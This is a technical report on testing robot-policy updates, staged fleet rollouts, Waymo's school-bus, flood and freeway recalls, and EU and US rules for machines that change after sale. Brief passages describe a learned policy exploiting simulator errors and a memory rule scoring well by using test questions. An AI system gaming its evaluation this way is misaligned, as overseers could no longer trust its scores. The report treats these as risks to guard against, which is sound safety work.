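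The averages alone can't show whether the improvement was due to chance. If the update had fixed seven cases and broken none, the same rise from 78 to 85 would have had less than a 1% probability of arising by chance. With the actual 19 fixes and 12 breaks, the probability is 14%. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) found the same ambiguity in published comparisons, where one pair of average scores can fit either a significant or an insignificant result. Teams should therefore publish the numbers of fixes and breaks.

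Many policies choose their actions partly at random, so a repaired policy can fail a case that the original passed even if the repair did no harm. If an unchanged policy that succeeds 90% of the time from every starting position is run twice from each of 100 positions, the second run will on average appear to fix nine cases and break nine. Rerunning each broken case several times with both versions helps to show whether the repair caused the failure.

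A test with no failures is also weak evidence when it has few trials. Suppose a skill that always worked now fails 20% of the time. Twenty trials will almost certainly include at least one failure. If it now fails 5% of the time, 36% of such tests will show no failures. Testing many tasks creates the opposite problem. With 50 old tasks and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, every update would produce two or three false alarms on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the tasks, but each test then needs more trials to detect real damage.

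Han and colleagues warn that an acceptable average can hide the loss of an essential skill. A robot that serves coffee should therefore have to stay within a separate limit on spills, however much its folding improves.

### Stopping a test early

With an ordinary statistical test, it is a mistake to stop after 20 of 50 planned trials because the new version is clearly ahead. Random streaks are common, and each extra check gives the team another chance to mistake one for a real improvement. With five evenly spaced checks, a test designed to give a false positive 5% of the time gives one about 14% of the time.

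Sequential tests allow for repeated checking. The one that Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, call N-SCORE works like a series of bets that the new version is better. It starts with a stake of X = 1, runs each version once, and updates the stake:

X ← X × [1 + ξ(r_new − r_old)]

where r_new and r_old are the two scores, between 0 and 1, and ξ is the fraction of the stake to bet. The test stops and declares the new version better when X reaches 20.

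With ξ = 0.5, a trial that only the new version passes multiplies X by 1.5, and one that only the old version passes halves it. When both pass or both fail, X stays the same. Eight wins without a loss are enough to take X from 1 past 20, since 1.5⁸ = 25.6. With one loss, the new version needs ten wins. If the new version is no better than the old one, X doesn't grow on average, so the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the team looks at the results. N-SCORE also adjusts ξ during the test, using only past trials.

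*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier method, STEP. It handles only success and failure, and the team must choose a maximum number of trials in advance, but it uses its permitted error more fully. In a comparison of two versions of a towel-folding policy, which succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials, STEP needed 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum. Overall, it needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

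Small differences between policies still take many trials to detect. Two policies that put a carrot on a plate succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, but this was too few trials for STEP to establish which was better. If those were the true success rates, a reliable comparison would have to allow for about 500 trials per policy.

Partial credit can shorten a test because it contains more information than success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues reanalysed comparisons of two policies on five simulated and five real tasks:

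| Test | Simulated trials, out of 2,000 | Real trials, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 |

An older sequential test with the same partial-credit scoring needed 604 simulated and 260 real trials, so most of the reduction in trials came from the scoring rather than from N-SCORE itself. The two kinds of scoring also measure different things. On an apple-cutting task, the test could distinguish the policies by partial credit after 29 trials of each, but still couldn't distinguish them by success rate after 50. The better policy got further through the task, but the test couldn't show that it finished more often.

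A team that tests several candidate repairs and picks the highest scorer may overestimate how well that policy works. If ten policies each succeed 80% of the time, there is about a 51% chance that at least one of them will succeed in 19 or 20 out of 20 trials. The team therefore needs to run new trials of the policy it picks.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends sequential testing to comparisons of several policies. Ten policies make 45 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction would give each pair a small, fixed share of the permitted error. AnyRank starts in a similar way, but when it settles one pair, it passes that pair's share to the others. It also runs new trials on the policies where they are most useful, and leaves policies tied if it can't separate them. In one comparison of four policies, it needed about half as many real trials as the Bonferroni method.

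### How tests flatter a new version

An operator who hopes a repair has worked may place a cup a little more conveniently for the new version. Blinding prevents this by hiding which version is running. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), the robot ran every version in random order from one starting position before the operator set up the next position. This order also spreads gradual changes, such as fading daylight or wear, about equally over the versions. If a team tests the old version in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, it can't separate the effect of the update from that of the light.

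Placing objects by eye isn't accurate enough to give each policy the same starting layout. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) gave operators an overlay of the desired scene to align objects with. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) restored each layout from photographs. Before scoring, it dropped five groups of trials whose layouts the researchers couldn't reproduce reliably. Dropping them after seeing the scores would have let the researchers discard inconvenient results.

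Whoever judges the outcome can be biased too. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) separates running the robot from judging the result, and schedules breaks to keep operators from getting tired and careless. A team should also write down what counts as success before the first trial. In one project that *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites, switching between two sets of thresholds for success changed the success rate on the same recordings by nearly 20 percentage points.

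When scores include partial credit, as the long-task scores in Learning While Deploying do, a policy that always finishes can get the same average as one that often fails. Success rates can't distinguish a robot that completes 90% of a task from one that never moves. Publishing both the average score and the success rate avoids the problem.

Retries can hide a regression. Suppose the old version succeeds on 90% of first attempts and the new one on 70%. With up to three independent attempts, the success rates become 99.9% and 97.3%, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to less than three. *RoboChallenge* (2025), which tests policies on real robots, therefore reports a progress score as well as a success rate. Retries lower the progress score, so a robot can complete a task and still score very badly. More than four failed retries in a row end the trial. A simpler safeguard is to record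 the success rate on first attempts separately and give both versions the same number of attempts and the same time.

### How far simulation can replace physical tests

A team can easily run thousands of simulated trials and repeat the starting conditions exactly, but how well the results predict real performance varies widely. Badithela and colleagues measured the correlation between real results and those from learned world models. It was 0.89 for towel folding, with a world model fine-tuned on recordings of the robot playing with objects. For six general-purpose policies tested in many different places, it was 0.05, which is practically useless. The rebuilt scenes in F4R had a correlation of 0.76.

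Simulation can greatly underestimate how well a single policy works on a real robot. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real trials of the same task. A team that relied on the simulator would have rejected it.

The simulator's own scoring may also be wrong:

- *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) rescored the same runs on three benchmarks with corrected success checks. Success rates fell on one benchmark and rose on another. On the third, errors in both directions partly cancelled, so the average changed by less than the share of wrong verdicts.
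- *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) found that 5 of 200 test scenes registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had done anything meaningful. A policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%.
- *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examined runs in which faulty contact physics flung objects away. Depending on how those runs would otherwise have ended, one policy's true success rate on five tasks was anywhere from 75.8% to 98.5%.

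A difference of a few percentage points between two versions means little if errors of this size affect one more than the other. Watching a sample of the recorded successes and failures would catch many of these errors.

A repaired policy also needs to be tested in a different simulator from the one it trained in. Han and colleagues point out that a simulator that matched reality may no longer do so for a policy trained to do well in it, because the policy can learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

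AnyRank uses simulated results cautiously. They influence how much of the permitted error each comparison gets at the start, but only real trials count as evidence, so a bad simulator can't raise the chance of a wrong ranking above the chosen limit. However, the simulated results saved few real trials. Even with the world model that had a correlation of 0.89, AnyRank needed 195 instead of 204. Simulation is probably more useful for searching thousands of old cases for possible regressions, which the team can then check on real robots.

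### A gate that compares old and new versions automatically

Teams that update often may want software to apply these rules. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BetaMem*, published in October, describe such a release gate for a robot's memory. BetaMem stores what the robot has seen, such as where somebody put a key, and follows rules about what to record, how long to keep it, how to find it and when to treat it as out of date. When the robot makes a mistake because of its memory, the gate works like this:

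1. A language model traces the mistake to one rule. If the evidence is too weak, nothing changes.
2. It proposes several changes to that rule alone.
3. A separate program replays the old and new rules on the same recorded observations and questions, none of which helped to produce the proposals.
4. A proposal stays in the running only if it reduces the original kind of mistake by a set amount, adds almost no unsupported changes to the memory, and keeps within limits on storage and time.
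5. The proposal with the best answers goes on to a small trial release.
6. If it passes, the system publishes it as a new version and keeps the previous one, a record of the change and the information needed to revert.

If no proposal passes, the old rules stay. The team sets the scoring method and the required improvement before the system generates any proposals, so nobody can relax them for a proposal they favour. For changes to what the robot keeps or forgets, the replay rebuilds the memory from the original recordings in order, without giving the rules access to later questions. Otherwise, a rule could score well by using the test questions to decide what to keep.

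The design is sensible, but no experiment in the paper measures how many bad changes the gate stops or how many good ones it rejects. The benchmark results are for the memory system as a whole.

BetaMem also leaves the model's weights and the robot's controller fixed, so its gate has never been tested on a change in how a robot moves. Replay works for memory because the gate can compare two sets of rules on the same question and recording. A new motor policy would move the arm somewhere else, and the old recording can't show what would have happened next. A gate for motor control could keep the preset limits and the stored previous version, but it would need physical trials from matched starting positions instead of replay. Every proposal would then take robot time, so the team could test far fewer.

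## Releasing updates to robots in service, and the rules that apply

A repaired policy can pass all its developers' tests and still have rare faults, because few teams can run the thousands of trials needed to rule them out. The first weeks in service are therefore further testing, and a staged release limits how many robots run the repaired policy during that time.

### Releasing in stages

For a fleet of 1,000 robots, a staged release might go like this:

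1. Run the new version silently beside the old one, which stays in control.
2. Give the new version control of ten robots at several different sites.
3. Extend it to 100 robots, and then to the rest, if the failure rate stays within limits set beforehand.
4. Keep the old version on every robot, so that operators can go back to it quickly.

Engineers call the first step shadow mode. The old and new versions receive the same camera images, and software records where their choices differ. This works well for yes-or-no decisions. If the old version of a driverless car waits for a bus and the new one would set off, that single disagreement is enough to alert an engineer. It works less well for a robot arm, because two good policies may reach for a cup along different paths, and most differences don't matter. Like replaying old recordings, shadow mode also can't show what would have happened if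 the robot had acted differently.

Ten robots will reveal a common fault within days, but probably not a rare one. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robots meets some unusual situation 2,000 times a week, and the new version handles it wrongly once in 1,000 times. The full fleet would show the fault about twice a week. Ten robots would meet the situation only 20 times a week and would take 50 weeks on average to show the fault once. A team worried about particular situations can put the first robots where those situations are common, and can end each stage after a set number of encounters instead of days.

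The team should also write the stopping rules before the release. If the old version fails 2% of the time and ten robots together make 1,000 attempts a day, about 20 failures a day are normal. Stopping the release at 35 failures in a day would interrupt a harmless update on only about 0.1% of days. If the update had doubled the failure rate, this rule would catch it on the first day about four times in five. Serious events need a stricter rule, such as stopping the first time a robot hits a person. The team should compare the updated robots with robots still running the old version on the same days, since a new product line or a change in the weather can raise the failure rate of both groups.

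### Why continuous learning makes rollback harder

To roll back an update, operators need to know which version each robot ran and when, and which earlier version worked. This is simple when a team releases an update once a month, but much harder in a system such as Learning While Deploying, which sends out new weights every 50 training steps.

A fleet that updated once a minute would produce 1,440 versions a day, and nobody could test them all. If a skill decayed over six hours, there would be no single bad update to undo. Storage is a smaller problem. A model with 5 billion parameters takes up about 10 GB at two bytes per parameter, so keeping every version would take about 14 TB a day.

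Restoring old weights also doesn't remove the bad recordings from the training store or reset any critic that learned from them. Further training could then reproduce the same fault. If each robot adapts separately, the fleet has no common version to return to, and a rollback may erase useful adjustments, such as one that compensates for a worn joint.

A reasonable compromise is to train a copy of the model continuously and release only tested snapshots, perhaps once a day. The fleet then responds more slowly to new problems, but operators always have a version they know worked.

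### Waymo's school-bus fix

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, offers an unusually well-documented example of repairing a whole fleet. It owns all its cars and can update them within days. Its filings describe software changes but don't specify whether engineers retrained a learned model, so the case is evidence about releasing and monitoring fixes rather than about learning.

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form manufacturers file with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The fault was a regression introduced in August 2025, when a new release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The change interacted with existing features that keep Waymo's cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles such as buses. As a result, the software sometimes registered a car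 that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo begins the release that contains the fault |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet has it |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring records the first known case |
| October | Engineers find the cause and write a fix |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to release the fix early |
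| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all 3,067 affected cars in steps |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

Waymo took 38 days from the first known case to decide on the release, and another 18 days to finish it. The company knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions. The recall recorded that a safety defect had existed and how the company had dealt with it. It changed nothing on the cars, because they all had the new software by then.

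The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on its buses and kept its own count of violations. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, lists 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after a letter of 5 November in which, according to the district, Waymo gave assurances that the updates were in place. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

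Those five don't prove that the fix failed. Waymo only began the rollout on 5 November, so some of the cars may still have had the old software. Without a record of what each car was running at the time, neither a regulator nor the company can properly evaluate the fix. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo for the software version involved in every incident and details of every relevant change since March 2020. For each change, Waymo had to give the versions before and after, and state whether it had withdrawn the old one and whether the two were interchangeable.

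Violations continued after the rollout ended. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that the Austin district had counted 23 by late January 2026. That is four more in about nine weeks, less than a third of the earlier weekly rate, although school holidays explain part of the drop. The fix probably helped, but it did not stop the violations, which is the aim of a repair.

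### A second route to the same failure

One of the later violations had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus that was picking up students. It then sent a query to a remote assistant, a human adviser in Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The National Transportation Safety Board describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

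The November fix may have worked as intended here, since the car stopped and the report doesn't indicate that the software judged the car to be blocking the bus. The new software would have passed a test that checked only for the original fault, even though the result for the students was the same. To find out whether a repair has held, a team should count every recurrence of the harm, whatever its cause, and diagnose each one without assuming the same cause as before. It should also test the people who help the robots and the questions the software sends them.

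### What the investigators have concluded

Neither agency has decided whether the fix was adequate. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause for the 12 January incident or the others in Austin. It opened its investigation in January 2026 and expected to need 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The board cannot force Waymo to follow its recommendations, but Lung and Carlson (2026) note in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that companies typically adopt them.

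In November 2026, NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a recall query, covering 2,895 cars, to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the rollout, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

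The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the rollout ended, while nearly a year passed between then and the query. If, for illustration, there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks and 30 in the following 50, then 60% came after the fix, yet the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to 0.6. The real rates remain unknown because, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, the total is not public.

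Waymo's own figure needs similar care, because a citation requires a camera or a witness and a police force that follows up, and because cars encounter fewer stopped school buses when schools close for the summer. The best measure would be violations per 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses, before and after the fix. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped bus, so the agency may be able to calculate this rate.

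### Restricting the robots until a fix is ready

The Austin district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it had a better fix. Waymo refused, saying it believed the recent software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The violations continued, and a district police official named Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. A fleet, by contrast, repeats a mistake until engineers change the software or restrict its use.

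Waymo responded much faster to a problem with flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but still drove into it. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. It filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on 6 May, covering 3,791 cars. In the report, Waymo called the restrictions an interim remedy and wrote that it was still developing the final one. NHTSA replied that Waymo would have to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

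An interim remedy of this kind leaves the fault in the software. A car that reached deep water on a fast road might still slow down without stopping, so the remedy depends on predicting where the water will be. The predictions were apparently not good enough in some places. Later in the spring, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Restricting use on the first day still seems the right response to a danger without a known fix, and would have been a cautious choice for the school buses too.

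A team may have to repeat the cycle, as Waymo did with a third problem. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, added measures to help the cars recognise and respond to closures, and lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars. It reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that it installed new software between 16 and 29 June and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

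In November, three more cars entered a closed section of a freeway south of San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, banned Waymo from all California freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country and, on 19 November, filed a new recall for closed lanes. It was still working on the remedy, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times). A second recall filed the same day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and the fix for that problem was already on the cars. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the two recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars.

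In both the freeway and school-bus faults, a car could give priority to the wrong one of two sensible aims. On the freeway, avoiding other hazards took priority over staying out of a closed lane. With the school bus, making way for the bus took priority over waiting for it. Tests that examine each aim separately would miss such faults. Robots with learned policies presumably face similar conflicts, but engineers can't look up which aim comes first in a learned policy.

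### What the law requires when a machine changes after sale

Most product law assumes that a machine stays as it was when the customer bought it. Legislators have begun to adapt, in different ways:

| Rule | Machines it covers | When an update needs a fresh assessment or approval |
|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety law | Road vehicles | Never, but the maker must recall vehicles that have a safety defect |
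| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery, including most robots | When an unplanned change adds a hazard or raises a risk enough to need new protective measures |
| EU AI Act | AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk | When an unplanned change affects compliance, or when the system's intended purpose changes |
| UN Regulation 156 | Road vehicles, in countries that apply it | When the update affects features covered by the vehicle's approval |
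| US medical-device law | Medical devices | When a significant change falls outside a plan that the regulator has authorised |

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves software updates in advance. A maker that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, even if a wireless update has already fixed the defect. On 24 November 2025, a week after Waymo finished its rollout, an NHTSA official asked by email whether the company had made a fix and would file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo favours further talks on how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

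States can impose stricter conditions through their permits. California's freeway ban stays in place until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work, so this particular repair in effect needs the state's approval. California also tightened its oversight and enforcement rules in April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A shirt-folding robot in an American home is not a vehicle, so it would mostly fall under general consumer-product law, which also relies on reports and recalls after something has gone wrong.

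The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic". Before selling such a machine, the maker must assess the hazards that its expected changes could create. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Neither the operator nor the machine may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The maker must also enable a log of the safety software versions installed after sale, covering five years from each upload.

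For a robot with a learned policy, these rules favour the design that safety engineers already recommend, which sets fixed limits on force, speed and space outside the part that learns. Updating the policy would then be less likely to count as a substantial modification. Anyone other than the maker who substantially modifies a machine takes on the maker's legal duties, and this could include a customer who fine-tunes a robot on its own data.

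The EU AI Act has a similar concept of substantial modification. If a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, its provider can describe the expected changes in the first assessment, and those changes then do not require another assessment. The provider must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later operation, as can happen when a policy trains on its own recordings.

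Many robot policies may fall outside the high-risk category of the EU AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats AI in machinery as high-risk if it is a product or safety component that needs an assessment by an outside body. A learned person-detector that stops the arm could well qualify, while a policy that only folds shirts inside fixed limits probably wouldn't. The Act's dates are also less settled than those of the machinery rules. The original text set 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, and manufacturers have pressed to remove machinery from the Act. Anyone planning a release in Europe will need to check which dates are in force.

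UN Regulation 156 governs the process of updating vehicle software more than the content of any one update. A carmaker needs a certified system for managing software, with a record of which versions each type of vehicle uses and a check on whether an update affects anything the authorities approved. If a wireless update fails halfway, the vehicle must return to the previous version or go into a safe state. The regulation doesn't require a way to reverse an update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive badly. The EU has applied the regulation to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States doesn't use this approval system, so the regulation doesn't cover Waymo's American taxis.

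Liability rules add a further incentive. A new EU directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. A maker also can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose later, from an update under its control.

### Approving a plan or approving each update

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving changes in advance. Under a December 2022 law, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new submission. Any significant change outside the plan goes back to the FDA.

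For example, the maker of a powered leg brace might plan to retrain its walking model on data from new patients. The plan could fix the maximum force, list the kinds of patient, require a minimum score on a set of tests, and state when the maker must go back to the old version. The plan wouldn't let the maker start selling the brace for climbing ladders.

The main argument for such plans is that they let teams release updates faster. If each review took 90 days and a team waited for each answer before submitting the next update, it could release only about four updates a year. Delay can also do harm. At the rate Austin recorded in autumn 2025, another 90 days with the faulty software would have meant about 19 more violations in that city alone, unless Waymo had taken its cars off the roads. Plans also make teams choose their tests and limits before they see the results.

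The case for fresh approval is that a plan can cover only what somebody thought of beforehand. Waymo's August release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. That sounds like a routine improvement, and a reasonable plan might well have allowed it. An outside reviewer could have asked how the new predictions would affect the features for priority vehicles, but a reviewer who didn't think of school buses would have missed the fault, as the company did.

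Small permitted changes can also add up. If a plan lets each update score one percentage point lower on old tasks than the previous version, ten updates could take a robot from 95% to 85% without breaking the rule. Comparing every update with the version the regulator originally approved prevents this. A plan also relies on the company to run its own tests honestly, so the regulator needs the right to inspect the results.

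For most robots, approving a plan seems the better default, provided it covers only updates that keep the same tasks, the same kinds of place and the same fixed limits on force and speed. Continuous learning could fit within such a plan if the maker treats every released snapshot as an update and tests it as one. A change to the tasks, places or limits should get a fresh review. So should a new fix for a problem that an earlier fix failed to solve, because the company's tests have then missed the problem at least once. California's freeway ban works much like this, since Waymo must now show the regulator that its next fix works before its driverless cars can return.
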